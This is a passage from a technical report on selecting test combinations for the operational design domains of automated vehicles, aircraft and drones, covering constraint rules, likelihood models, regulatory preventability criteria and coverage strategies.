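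Two other faults arose from how functions worked together. In the first, the locomotive stopped unnecessarily for a cube on the neighbouring track. The lidar had detected the cube, but the map described the 1.5-kilometre route with only 27 points, so the software misplaced the locomotive's path on curves. If the points were evenly spaced, they would be about 58 metres apart, and on a curve with a radius of 200 metres a straight line between two of them would be up to 2.1 metres off the track. A lidar test without the map would have passed. In the second fault, the software recognised a signal correctly but reported the wrong setting in a different message. The case without a cube also showed that KaITrain had no function for stopping at its destination.

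Testing micro-ODDs one at a time can miss what happens when conditions change during a manoeuvre, a case Koopman and colleagues consider especially challenging. The vehicle in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and detects an obstacle 90 metres away. It needs 61 metres to stop on the wet road, so it passes every test in the wet micro-ODD. It also passes in the snowy micro-ODD, where it drives more slowly. But if it reacts for one second on the wet road, brakes for 20 metres and then reaches snow, it needs 92 metres in total and hits the obstacle. Tests therefore also have to cross the boundaries between micro-ODDs, including during hard braking.

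## Removing impossible combinations

Grouping shortens the parameter list, but the grid built from it still contains impossible combinations. If an ODD includes both falling snow and air temperatures of 25 °C, the grid has a cell for snow falling at 25 °C. Engineers can delete such cells without losing any safety evidence, provided that the combinations are impossible. "Impossible" needs a narrow definition, because coverage figures will not show that a deleted combination is missing.

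A combination is impossible if physics rules it out, if it contradicts itself, or if the system enforces a limit that prevents it. Physics rules out falling snow at 25 °C, and "no vehicle ahead" contradicts "vehicle ahead travelling at 20 m/s". Enforced limits need more care, because many limits in an ODD are only instructions. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, describes one limit of each kind. The software let the operator switch on automated driving only along routes that Uber had already mapped, so automated driving elsewhere was impossible as long as the software worked. Uber also prohibited automated driving in heavy rain and snow but relied on the operator to comply, so it could still happen.

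Stefani and colleagues remove a combination only if it is "provably infeasible or non-critical". These two criteria need separate evidence. Feasibility depends on the world and the limits on the system, while criticality depends on what the system does when the combination occurs, which can change with the next software release.

Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing*, make a similar distinction for software. A hard constraint marks a combination that would stop the test from running, and a soft constraint marks one that testers judge not worth running. The distinction doesn't fit ODDs exactly, because a simulator may run snow at 25 °C, and a test track may have no way to produce black ice, which can occur on a road.

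If impossible combinations stay in the grid, coverage can never reach 100%, and an invalid test can leave valid combinations untested. Suppose a suite combines low sun with worn lane markings in only one test, and that test also specifies falling snow at 25 °C, so the simulator rejects it. A count based on the test plan will include low sun with worn markings, although nobody has tested them together. Wu and colleagues call this masking. They also warn that an invalid test may run and give a result that looks like a real failure.

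### Writing the rules

Engineers write most exclusions in one of four forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Forbidden pair | Falling snow with air temperature above 15 °C |
| If-then condition | If the vehicle is inside a tunnel, precipitation is "none" |
| Inequality | Speed² / curve radius ≤ 12 m/s² |
| Switched-off parameter | If there is no vehicle ahead, its speed and the gap to it have no value |

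The forms are largely interchangeable. If precipitation has six levels, the tunnel rule is equivalent to five forbidden pairs, one for each level other than "none". An inequality can expand into a long list of forbidden combinations. In an example from Wu and colleagues, three parameters each take the value 0, 1 or 2 and must add up to at least 3, which forbids ten of the 27 combinations.

A parameter that applies only under some conditions needs an extra value, "not applicable", and rules that require this value exactly when the parameter does not apply. For example, a grid that combines the presence or absence of a vehicle ahead with five gaps and four speeds for that vehicle has 40 cells. The 20 cells without a vehicle ahead all describe the same empty lane, so setting gap and speed to "not applicable" merges them into one and leaves 21 cells in total.

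Not every ODD format can express rules about combinations of parameters. Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023) note, following EASA, that the permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, ISO 34503 allows conditional expressions as well as inclusions and exclusions. However, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points to a detailed ODD framework whose structure cannot handle such constraints, so a team that uses it has to keep them somewhere else. An exclusion in an ODD document also differs from a constraint on the grid, because it marks a condition in which the system is not meant to work but which can still occur.

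Rules that name forbidden values are safer than rules that list allowed ones, because values may be added later. When precipitation can only be none, rain or snow, "above 15 °C, precipitation is none or rain" and "above 15 °C, precipitation is not snow" remove the same cells. If someone later adds hail, the first rule removes hail in warm weather, which is when many hailstorms happen, while the second keeps it. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with abstract values.

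A rule can also have no effect. Skoglund and colleagues give the example of a rule that lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes trucks. Their template already sets a minimum of 2.7 metres, so the truck rule removes no combinations unless someone lowers that minimum.

### Implied constraints and contradictions

Two rules can together forbid a combination that neither of them mentions. Consider a vehicle with a limiter that holds it to 80 km/h in heavy rain. The grid has three levels of rain (none, light and heavy), two limiter states (on and off) and four speed bins (0–40, 40–80, 80–100 and 100–120 km/h), or 24 combinations. The engineer writes two rules:

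- Heavy rain cannot occur with the limiter off, because the system switches it on.
- A speed above 80 km/h cannot occur with the limiter on.

The two rules remove four and six combinations, leaving 14. None of the 14 has both heavy rain and a speed above 80 km/h, although no rule forbids that pair.

The team needs to work out the implied constraint if it counts pairs of parameter values. Without it, heavy rain at 80–100 km/h would stay on the list of untested pairs forever, because no valid test can contain it. If the team counts only complete combinations, it can skip this step, because the other constraints have already removed the impossible ones.

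A constraint solver finds such pairs by looking for a contradiction. The engineer gives it a true-or-false variable for every value of every parameter and requires each parameter to take exactly one value. The two rules and the requirement for the limiter then become

¬(heavy ∧ off), ¬(on ∧ fast), on ∨ off

where "fast" stands for the 80–100 km/h bin, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". To check the pair, the engineer adds "heavy ∧ fast" and asks for any solution. Heavy rain makes "off" false and the speed makes "on" false, but one of them has to be true. There is no solution, so the pair is impossible under these rules.

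A program can also derive the implied constraints directly from the forbidden combinations. It looks for a parameter whose values each appear in some forbidden combination, as "on" and "off" both do here. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015) compared their tool, which works this way, with one that uses constraint solving. On 35 systems, their tool was faster, by up to a factor of about 100 for some large ones.

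The solver's answer is correct only if its rules are. Fast driving in heavy rain is probably the most dangerous cell in the grid, and removing it is valid only if the rain sensor and the speed limiter both work. Even if they do, rain can begin while the vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h, and the vehicle will be above the limit until it slows down.

Contradictory rules can remove far more combinations than their writers intended. Suppose the ODD covers only motorways, and a rule left over from a previous release requires the limiter to be off on motorways. Another rule requires it to be on in heavy rain, so all combinations with heavy rain disappear. Eight combinations remain, and eight tests in no rain or light rain bring coverage to 100%. If the team then fixes rain at "heavy" for a wet-weather campaign, no combinations remain. A script that lists untested combinations will return an empty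 list, just as it would after a complete campaign.

Software can check for this automatically. Wu and colleagues describe a method that uses a solver to look for inconsistent rules, redundant rules and parameter values that no valid combination contains. The last check would have found the missing heavy rain. Counting the remaining combinations after each new rule also helps, since someone should investigate a drop from 14 to eight. In another method in the survey, testers see which values of a few parameters can still occur together and confirm that they expected this.

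### Inequalities and bins

Many physical limits are inequalities between continuous parameters, but the grid consists of bins. For example, a car following a curve of radius r at a steady speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. On a flat road, tyre friction has to supply it, and UCF Pressbooks' *Applications of Newton's Laws* derives the required friction coefficient as v²/(rg).

Normal tyres cannot sustain steady cornering at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a curve of 50-metre radius. The acceleration is 900/50 = 18 m/s², which needs a friction coefficient of about 1.84. UCF Pressbooks' *Further Applications of Newton's Laws* lists 1.0 for rubber on dry concrete and 0.7 on wet. After the Uber crash in Tempe, police calculated that the vehicle could have braked at an average of 0.92 g at the site, which fits the dry-road figure.

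For a bin, the engineer has to show that every point in it is impossible. Sideways acceleration is lowest at the slowest speed and the widest radius, so checking that one corner is enough. The table applies this to curves with a radius of 40 to 60 metres. It sets the limit at 12 m/s², somewhat above the grip of ordinary tyres on dry concrete:

| Speed (m/s) | Lowest acceleration (m/s²) | At the midpoint (m/s²) | Highest acceleration (m/s²) | Steady cornering |
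|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 10.0 | Keep |
| 20–25 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 15.6 | Keep |
| 25–30 | 10.4 | 15.1 | 22.5 | Keep |
| 30–35 | 15.0 | 21.1 | 30.6 | Remove |

The bin from 25 to 30 m/s contains both possible and impossible combinations. A script that checked only midpoints would delete it, because the lateral acceleration at its midpoint is 15.1 m/s², above the limit of 12. But the bin must stay, because a car can take a curve of 60-metre radius at 25 m/s, which requires only 10.4 m/s². Only about 7% of the bin's area is possible, so a test drawn at random from it will usually be invalid. The team therefore needs to apply the inequality twice, first to decide which bins to keep and then to choose valid values inside them.

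The limit is deliberately generous because a typical value could exclude conditions that really occur. A wet-road coefficient of 0.7 narrowly keeps the 20–25 m/s bin, whose least demanding case requires 0.68. A coefficient of 0.66, which rounds to the published 0.7, would remove it. UCF Pressbooks treats such coefficients as approximate.

The formula also assumes a flat road. Banking helps a car to turn, and with a friction coefficient of 1.0, a slope of just over 16 degrees would make 30 m/s possible on the 50-metre curve. Ordinary roads are much flatter than that, but some test tracks are not. The exclusion therefore depends on the road's sideways slope, which the team has to record even if it is not an ODD parameter.

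Checking one corner works here because acceleration always rises with speed and falls with radius. If a formula rises and then falls within a bin, the extreme may lie away from the corners. The engineer then needs a guaranteed bound over the whole bin, and should keep the bin whenever the bound is inconclusive. The collision-avoidance study later in this report also derives a limit on the altitude difference between two aircraft from motion.

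### Entering a curve too fast

A car can enter the 50-metre curve at 30 m/s even though it cannot follow the curve at that speed. If its tyres can provide 9.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration, the tightest circle it can follow at 30 m/s has a radius of 92 metres. Even if it steers perfectly from the start of the bend, it runs wide by a metre in about half a second. A rule that forbids combining 30 m/s with a 50-metre radius would remove this dangerous case.

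The mistake is to apply a limit on steady motion to the starting conditions of a test. Speed and radius in a test specification usually describe how the scenario begins, so the exclusion should refer to speed held through the curve, and approach speed should stay in the grid as a separate parameter.

Keeping the combination of a 30 m/s approach and a curve too tight for that speed leads to useful tests. The car can hold the curve at up to about 22 m/s. Slowing from 30 to 22 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 34 metres, and the car travels another 30 during a one-second reaction time. It must therefore recognise the curve at least 64 metres ahead, so the tests should include fog, missing signs and an error in the map.

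The US Federal Highway Administration's *Roadside Design Improvements at Curves* reports that 27% of fatal crashes occur on curves and that 80% of those are roadway departures. Roadway departures on curves therefore make up more than a fifth of all fatal crashes, though not all of them are caused by excess speed.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the Uber vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", so the design had in effect excluded a condition that then occurred. The finding concerns the system's design, not a test plan, but an exclusion in a test plan can rest on the same assumption.

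The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. However, it did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, and it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. Together, these choices acted much like an implied constraint, because the software could not predict a correct crossing path for an object whose classification kept changing. It alternated between classifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never classified her as a pedestrian.

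The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the vehicle was travelling at 44 mph. Stopping would have taken about 41 metres within the system's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. But it identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second, as designed.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, so the design assumption was one factor among several. Uber also had reason to doubt that assumption. Its vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed midblock, and operator training covered such crossings. Arizona law prohibited the woman's crossing but did not make it impossible.

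### Checking a proposed exclusion

Before deleting a combination, the team should be able to answer three questions in writing:

1. What makes it impossible? The answer should be a physical limit with its assumptions, a contradiction in the definitions, or a mechanism that prevents it.
2. Who or what enforces it? Physics and logic need no enforcement. Otherwise the team should name the component, and treat a rule that depends on people's compliance as no barrier at all.
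3. What happens if a sensor is wrong or another road user breaks the rule? If the combination could then occur, or appear to the system to occur, the team needs a test for that case.

| Proposed exclusion | What makes it impossible | What could break it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 30 m/s on a flat 50 m curve | Tyre grip | A car can enter the curve at that speed | Remove steady cornering, keep approach speed |
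| Falling snow at 25 °C | Physics | A faulty thermometer can report 25 °C in snow | Remove the weather, add a sensor-fault test |
| Automated driving off the map | A software check | An error in the vehicle's position | Remove, but test the check and position errors |
| Automated driving in heavy rain | Nothing; the operator must comply | Rain starts, or the operator misjudges it | Keep |
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | Nothing; the law prohibits it | People cross anyway | Keep |

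Engineers can also test an exclusion by trying to produce the combination. Wu and colleagues describe doing this for software by generating cases on both sides of a constraint, checking which ones the real program accepts, and correcting either the program or the constraint if the two don't match. For the speed limiter, the team would start heavy rain while the vehicle is travelling at 110 km/h, disconnect the rain sensor, and measure how long the vehicle stays above 80 km/h. If it stays there for ten seconds, the team has to put fast driving in heavy rain back into the grid.

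## Setting aside unlikely or low-risk combinations

The combinations left after the last step can all occur, but there may still be far too many to test. Engineers often set aside those that seem too rare or too harmless to be worth testing. Unlike snow at 25 °C, some of these combinations will eventually occur in operation, and nobody will have checked how the system behaves in them. The team therefore has to estimate the risk it accepts by leaving them out.

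For one combination c, the risk is

P(c) × P(failure | c) × harm

where P(c) is the share of operation spent in that combination. An exclusion for rarity depends only on the first factor. An exclusion for low criticality depends on the other two, and needs evidence about how the system behaves. Knowing that black ice in a tunnel is rare tells an engineer nothing about what the vehicle does on it.

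### Many small omissions add up

Suppose a team omits 100,000 combinations, each of which makes up one ten-millionth of operation. Together they make up 100,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.01, or 1% of operation. In a fleet that drives ten million hours a year, each omitted combination occurs for only about one hour a year, but together they account for 100,000 hours of driving in untested conditions.

Since the system might fail every time in those conditions, the team can only say that

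P(failure) ≤ P(failure in a tested combination) + P(omitted combinations)

In aviation, 1% is a large share to omit. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues, 2018) cites the European Commission's target of fewer than one accident per ten million commercial flights by 2050. If 1% of flights met omitted conditions, meeting the target would require fewer than one accident per 100,000 of those flights, even if no other flight had an accident. Without tests in those conditions, the team would need other evidence that the accident rate was that low.

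A probability cut-off for each combination therefore needs a limit on the total probability of the combinations omitted. The team can omit combinations in order of estimated probability, starting with the least likely, until their probabilities add up to the limit. If the limit is one in 100,000 and each combination has a probability of one in ten million, the team can omit 100 of them instead of 100,000.

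A limit on the total probability of the combinations set aside also protects against an effect of bin size. If a combination of ten parameters makes up one in 100,000 of operation, a cut-off of one in ten million keeps it. If the team then splits every bin in two, the combination becomes 1,024 smaller ones with an average probability of about one in 100 million. Most or all of them may now fall below the cut-off, although road conditions have not changed. Their probabilities still add up to one in 100,000, so a limit on the total is much harder to bypass by accident.

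### Estimating how often a combination occurs

The simplest estimate of a combination's frequency multiplies the frequencies of the separate parameter values, which is correct only if the parameters are independent. In the 1,000 hours of driving records used earlier to illustrate grouping, 102 hours had rain and 118 had a wet road. Multiplying these shares predicts 12 hours of rain on a wet road and 90 hours of rain on a dry one, but the recorded figures are 100 hours and 2 hours. Engineers therefore need a model of the joint distribution, and three kinds are common.

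A kernel density estimate takes recorded operating points as its input. It places a smooth bump, the kernel, on each of the N records and averages them:

f(x) = (1/N) × the sum of K(x − xᵢ) over all records xᵢ

The probability of a combination is the volume under this surface within its bins. The engineer has to choose the width of the bumps. The choice matters little near many records, but far from any record the estimate consists entirely of the bumps' tails. For example, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) bumps in one dimension, increasing the width from 1 unit to 1.5 multiplies the estimated density five units from a single record by almost 700. A team could therefore move a combination across the cut-off just by changing the width.

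A Bayesian network breaks the joint distribution into smaller conditional ones. Its inputs are a graph of which parameters influence which, and a table for each parameter that gives its probabilities for every setting of its parents in the graph. For season, temperature, precipitation and road surface, the network might calculate

P(season) × P(temperature | season) × P(precipitation | season, temperature) × P(surface | temperature, precipitation)

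With five temperature bins and six levels of precipitation, the table for road surface has 30 rows. If the records contain no heavy snow in the coldest bin, that row is empty. Entering zero for ice in that row would give every combination of ice, heavy snow and the coldest temperatures a probability of zero. A missing arrow in the graph can cause similar errors, because it amounts to an assumption of independence that perhaps nobody has checked.

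The tables also become hard to maintain. A parameter with five bins and three parents of five bins each needs 125 rows, and adding one bin to a parent changes many of them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) avoids writing these tables by hand. The engineer describes the possible objects and conditions, then gives the overall frequency of each value and a function for each dependency, such as how temperature varies with season. Algorithms turn this description into a complete Bayesian network. Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach by modelling automatic train operation, including tracks, signals and weather. Wiesbrock also reports that, in earlier experiments on a simple example, even rough statistical models did significantly better than test selection by combinations alone. The functions also fill the empty rows, so where data is sparse, the estimates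 are still the engineer's assumptions.

Vine copulas separate how often each value occurs from how values occur together. By a theorem of the mathematician Abe Sklar, a joint distribution F can be written as

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where F₁ to F_d are the distributions of the single parameters and C, the copula, contains only their dependence. A vine builds C from copulas for two parameters at a time. It needs d(d − 1)/2 of them, so 12 parameters need 66. The inputs are joint measurements of all the parameters, from which software selects a suitable formula for each pair.

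The choice of formula matters most for extremes. Suppose two conditions each occur in one record out of 1,000. If they are independent, they occur together once in a million records. If half of their occurrences coincide, they occur together once in 2,000 records, 500 times as often. A data set of 1,000 records contains each condition about once, so it can't reliably distinguish the two cases. A Gaussian copula, a common default, treats the most extreme values as nearly independent unless the correlation is perfect. *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies* (2017) tested this default on two computer models of truss structures whose inputs had other forms of dependence. The Gaussian assumption gave biased results, while vine copulas were significantly more precise, even when the software had to infer their structure from limited data.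 Vine copulas are less convenient for "what if" questions. As Hanebeck (2025) notes, some of their conditional densities have no closed formula and require integration, so finding the distribution of wind for a particular landing weight and temperature may need further sampling.

All three models also reflect the behaviour of the drivers in the records. Human drivers slow down in snow, so high speed in snow will be rare in their data. An automated vehicle that fails to recognise snow won't slow down, so the combination could become common. For this reason, Stefani and colleagues warn against treating a statistical association as causal and turning it into a constraint.

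### When a combination is missing from the data

A combination that never appears in the records is not necessarily rare. If it does not occur in N independent records, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To show with that confidence that the probability is below one in ten million, a team needs about 30 million independent records without an occurrence. Consecutive seconds of one journey are not independent records, because the weather and the road hardly change between them.

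*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* shows how much of a domain recorded data can leave out. Its method derives the ODD itself from the data, by placing a kernel on each distinct recorded state and combining them into an affinity score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Here αᵢ(x) is the contribution of record i, which is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. A condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The method uses held-back records to set this threshold according to the share of future valid records that the team accepts may fall outside, such as 10%. The score resembles a kernel density estimate but does not measure likelihood, because the method merges repeated observations before it places the kernels, so a state that aircraft enter every day counts no more than one they entered once.

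The study applied the method to vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. It then drew a million new points for each system, half spread over ranges slightly wider than permitted and half close to recorded states. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the threshold chosen for a 10% loss, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% applies to conditions distributed like the records, whereas many of the new points lay in valid regions that the records didn't cover. A team that treated low affinity as proof of rarity would have set aside a large part of the domain the system was supposed to handle.

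The result also depends on kernel width when data are sparse. In an artificial domain with five parameters and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the default width rule produced a region that overlapped the true one by at most 3%, measured as the shared volume divided by the total volume the two regions cover. A narrower width raised the overlap to as much as 59%. Calibrating the threshold on held-back records kept the loss of valid records near its target, but it can't be used to determine which unrecorded conditions are safe or common.

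The total probability of the omitted combinations is much easier to check than the probability of each one. The team fixes the list of omissions, then checks independent records that it did not use to write the list. If none of 300,000 such records falls into any omitted combination, their total probability is below about one in 100,000 with 95% confidence, however many combinations are on the list. This works only if the records come from the places, seasons and traffic in which the system will operate.

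### Ranking combinations without removing dimensions

A joint-likelihood model attaches a probability to each combination but does not remove any parameters. Ten parameters with five bins each still have about 9.8 million combinations after the model is fitted. Stefani and colleagues stress that this is true of vine copulas, Bayesian networks and kernel density estimates. The number of combinations falls only when someone decides to drop the least likely ones, and the researchers add that the certification authority has to accept this relaxation. If every combination must be tested, however unlikely, the model can still help to decide which tests to run first.

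Likelihood models can also help engineers search for rare failures, which is better than simply discarding whatever is rare. The 2018 study by Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues estimated the probability that an airliner runs off the end of the runway. It described each landing by 12 factors, including headwind, landing mass, touchdown point and the delay before braking. A physical model calculated the stop margin, which is the length of runway left when the aircraft comes to rest and is negative in an overrun.

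Overruns are so rare that random sampling would waste nearly all its runs on ordinary landings. The study used subset simulation instead, which approaches the failure in stages:

1. Simulate 10,000 landings at random.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest stop margins.
3. Generate 10,000 new landings from these, all with margins at least as small as the worst tenth of the previous stage.
4. Repeat until enough landings end in an overrun, and multiply the probabilities of the stages.

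Six successive stages, each with a probability of one in ten, give an overall probability of one in a million. Reaching that level in stages takes about 60,000 to 70,000 simulated landings, while plain random sampling would need 100 million to produce about 100 overruns.

The standard procedure generates the factors independently, so the team added a vine copula to represent the dependence between them. At each new stage, the software removes the dependence from the landings it has kept, generates new ones independently, and restores the dependence before running the physical model. For landings on a dry runway with the second-highest flap setting, the estimates were around one in a million. They were higher with the copula than without it and varied more from run to run. Höhndorf and colleagues suggest that accidents often involve several unusual values at once, which assuming independence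 makes too rare. They acknowledge that nobody knows the true probability, so the comparison can't show which estimate is closer. Still, anyone who used the independent model to set aside unlikely combinations might discard some that lead to overruns.

Höhndorf, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) applied the same two methods to AI-based systems in *Artificial Intelligence Verification Based on Operational Design Domain (ODD) Characterizations Utilizing Subset Simulation*. According to Stefani and colleagues, Höhndorf and colleagues use vine copulas to describe how the operational parameters depend on one another, discard implausible or unlikely combinations, and concentrate on realistic conditions when estimating the probability of failure. Stefani and colleagues object that the method takes more work as parameters are added, since each pair adds dependence parameters that may be hard to measure.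 An estimate of failure probability also cannot replace a list of untested combinations if the authority asks for one.

### Cut-ins that a careful driver could prevent

Excluding combinations by criticality requires a boundary between those that matter and those that don't. Stefani and colleagues, whose case study is examined later, exclude pairs of aircraft that are moving apart vertically. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets a boundary at the high-criticality end, where a collision may be so hard to avoid that the regulation doesn't hold the system responsible.

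Under the 2021 text of UN R157, reproduced by Lexploria, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation at first applied only up to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added lane changes from January 2023.

For a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed, the 2021 text gives a formula for when the system has to avoid a collision:

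time-to-collision > v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. To remove that difference by braking at 6 m/s², the automated vehicle needs a gap of v²/(2 × 6). Dividing by v turns the gap into a time, and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay. The time counts from the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. Its sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

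If the other car is 1.9 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, its tyre has to move 1.1 metres sideways to reach the reference line. At one metre per second this takes 1.1 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision if the gap is large enough. At two metres per second it takes 0.55 seconds, and the formula no longer requires the system to avoid a collision, however large the gap.

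The amended regulation also offers two models of a "competent and careful" driver, from which manufacturers and authorities can take guidance about what is preventable. The first notices a cut-in when the other car is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 0.774 g. With the other car moving sideways at one metre per second, these figures give the following minimum gaps at the reference line:

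| Difference in speed | Smallest gap at which the formula requires avoidance | Smallest gap at which the model driver avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.6 m | 2.4 m |
| 20 km/h | 4.5 m | 5.9 m |
| 30 km/h | 8.7 m | 10.5 m |

Under the formula, a cut-in with a gap of five metres and a speed difference of 20 km/h is preventable, but the model driver would hit the other car. A team that used only the driver model to select its tests would discard a case that the system must pass under the formula. The boundary between preventable and unpreventable cut-ins would also move on a wet road, because the model's braking figures assume good grip. Both driver models avoid collisions only by braking, so they count as unpreventable some cut-ins that a vehicle could avoid by steering.

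Even a combination that makes a collision unpreventable should stay in the tests. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the system is still expected to reduce the severity of such a collision. If the gap is four metres and the speed difference is 20 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds hits the other car at about 9 km/h, rather than the 20 km/h it would reach without reacting. The team can remove the combination from the tests that count any collision as a failure, but the combination then needs another pass criterion, such as a maximum impact speed.

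ISO 34502, the international standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, uses the same phrase, "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", to choose critical scenarios. Regulation 157 quantifies "preventable" for a few manoeuvres and leaves "foreseeable" largely to judgement. Under the ISO standard, traffic data help to establish which parameter ranges are foreseeable, and the abilities of a competent and careful driver determine which of those scenarios are preventable. Judging what is foreseeable again requires estimating likelihood, and joint estimates are unreliable where data are sparse. Designers can also wrongly dismiss a scenario as unforeseeable. A designer might have done so with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's own operators had reported such people before the crash in Tempe.

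### Fuzzy ranking for mine drones

A sharp boundary also puts nearly identical cases into different categories. A drone in an underground mine might fly through one tunnel with 0.98 metres of clearance on each side and another with 1.02 metres. If "narrow" means less than one metre of clearance, the first tunnel may count as high-risk and the second as low-risk, although the difference would hardly affect the drone.

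Fuzzy logic replaces each category with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose a clearance of 0.8 metres or less is fully narrow, one of 1.2 metres or more is not narrow at all, and membership falls linearly in between. The two tunnels are then narrow to degrees of 0.55 and 0.45. For a rule such as "if the tunnel is narrow and the light is poor, risk is high", the degree of high risk is usually the smaller of the degrees for narrowness and poor light. If the light is poor to a degree of 0.7, the rule gives the tunnels high risk to degrees of 0.55 and 0.45. Other rules assign medium and low risk, and the software combines the results into one score.

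*Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz, Paterson and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide which situations to test first for drones in mines, where tunnels are narrow, lighting varies and obstacles move. Many cases that sharp categories would label high-risk become medium-risk. Proma and colleagues consider this a finer-grained assessment that still covers hazardous situations.

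A shorter list of high-risk cases saves effort, but it is an improvement only if the demoted cases fail less often or less severely. The ranking depends on the chosen membership curves and rules, and a poor choice can demote a dangerous case. Running a sample of the demoted cases would test for this. The scores are not probabilities, so a team can't add them up to find the total risk of the cases it has left out. They are better suited to ordering tests than to deleting combinations.

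### Strict completeness or expected use

Stefani and colleagues want every remaining combination tested, however unlikely, unless the authority agrees that combinations can be excluded by likelihood. Wiesbrock wants tests in proportion to how often conditions occur in operation. If a team draws 100,000 tests at random in those proportions, a combination that makes up one ten-millionth of operation has only a 1% chance of being tested.

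Wiesbrock observes that a learned system always makes some mistakes, so a single failed test does not show that it is unfit, and a single passed test proves little either. His example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and a test set in that ratio would give 90.7%. If the customer asked for 90%, the first tester passes the system and the second rejects it, although both ran their tests correctly. A suite with one test per combination has the same problem, because its average is a poor measure of performance in use.

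Testing each combination once is also a weak check of that combination. If the system fails at 10% of the points inside it, a test at a random point passes nine times out of ten. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, and that equal weighting can direct effort towards improbable conditions. They reply that coverage at least gives an explicit list of what nobody has tested. Testing by expected use gives no such list, and it relies on probabilities that are least certain for the rare combinations it leaves out.

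Choosing tests by expected use also becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of tests needed to distinguish a system whose failure rate is at the limit from one that fails half as often. With a 5% chance of mistaking either system for the other, about 31,500 tests are needed for a limit of one failure in 1,000, and about 31.5 million for a limit of one in a million.

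Wiesbrock's reply to the neglect of rare conditions is to separate the choice of tests from the weight of their results. A team can test rare conditions heavily, then weight each group of results by its share of operation. An illustration:

| Conditions | Share of operation | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 99.9% | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

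The raw failure rate is 202 out of 21,000, or almost 1%. Weighted by expected use, the rate is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2, or about 0.03%. Drawing 21,000 tests by expected use would have put only about 21 in the rare conditions. However, weighting can't make up for missing tests, because a condition without any tests has no failure rate to weight. Wiesbrock's method therefore needs completeness too, at least for every condition with a non-negligible probability. An aviation team following the EASA guidance that Stefani and colleagues apply needs both completeness and representativeness, which means that the tests or data follow the distribution of conditions expected in operation.

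The weighted average can still hide a high failure rate in the rare condition. If the requirement is a failure rate below 0.1%, this system passes even though it fails one time in five when the rare condition occurs. Wiesbrock describes a similar case, a detector that misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin and still roughly meets its average target. He concludes that the limit has to apply to each group separately. Setting a separate limit also works for rare weather or unusual traffic.

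Strict completeness is the safer choice when the grid is small enough to test, because it doesn't depend on estimates of rare events. When the grid is too large, a team has little choice but to use likelihood to decide which combinations to omit, but the harm each could cause should limit those omissions. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems* outlines a way to combine a probabilistic model of the ODD with an analysis of how the system can fail, which would supply information about both likelihood and harm. A rare combination that could kill someone should stay on the test list even if omitting it would keep the total omitted probability within the limit.

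## Dividing parameter ranges into bins

The counts of combinations so far have taken the bins as given, but someone has to choose them, and the choice affects both how many tests the team needs and how much evidence a passed test provides. Regulators offer little guidance on this choice. According to Stefani and colleagues, a report by EASA and Collins Aerospace proposes dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples, but does not specify how large the subspaces should be.

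### What a bin assumes

Binning merges neighbouring values, so it is safe only under the same condition as other merges. The system must give the same outcome everywhere in a combination, or one test cannot represent the rest of it.

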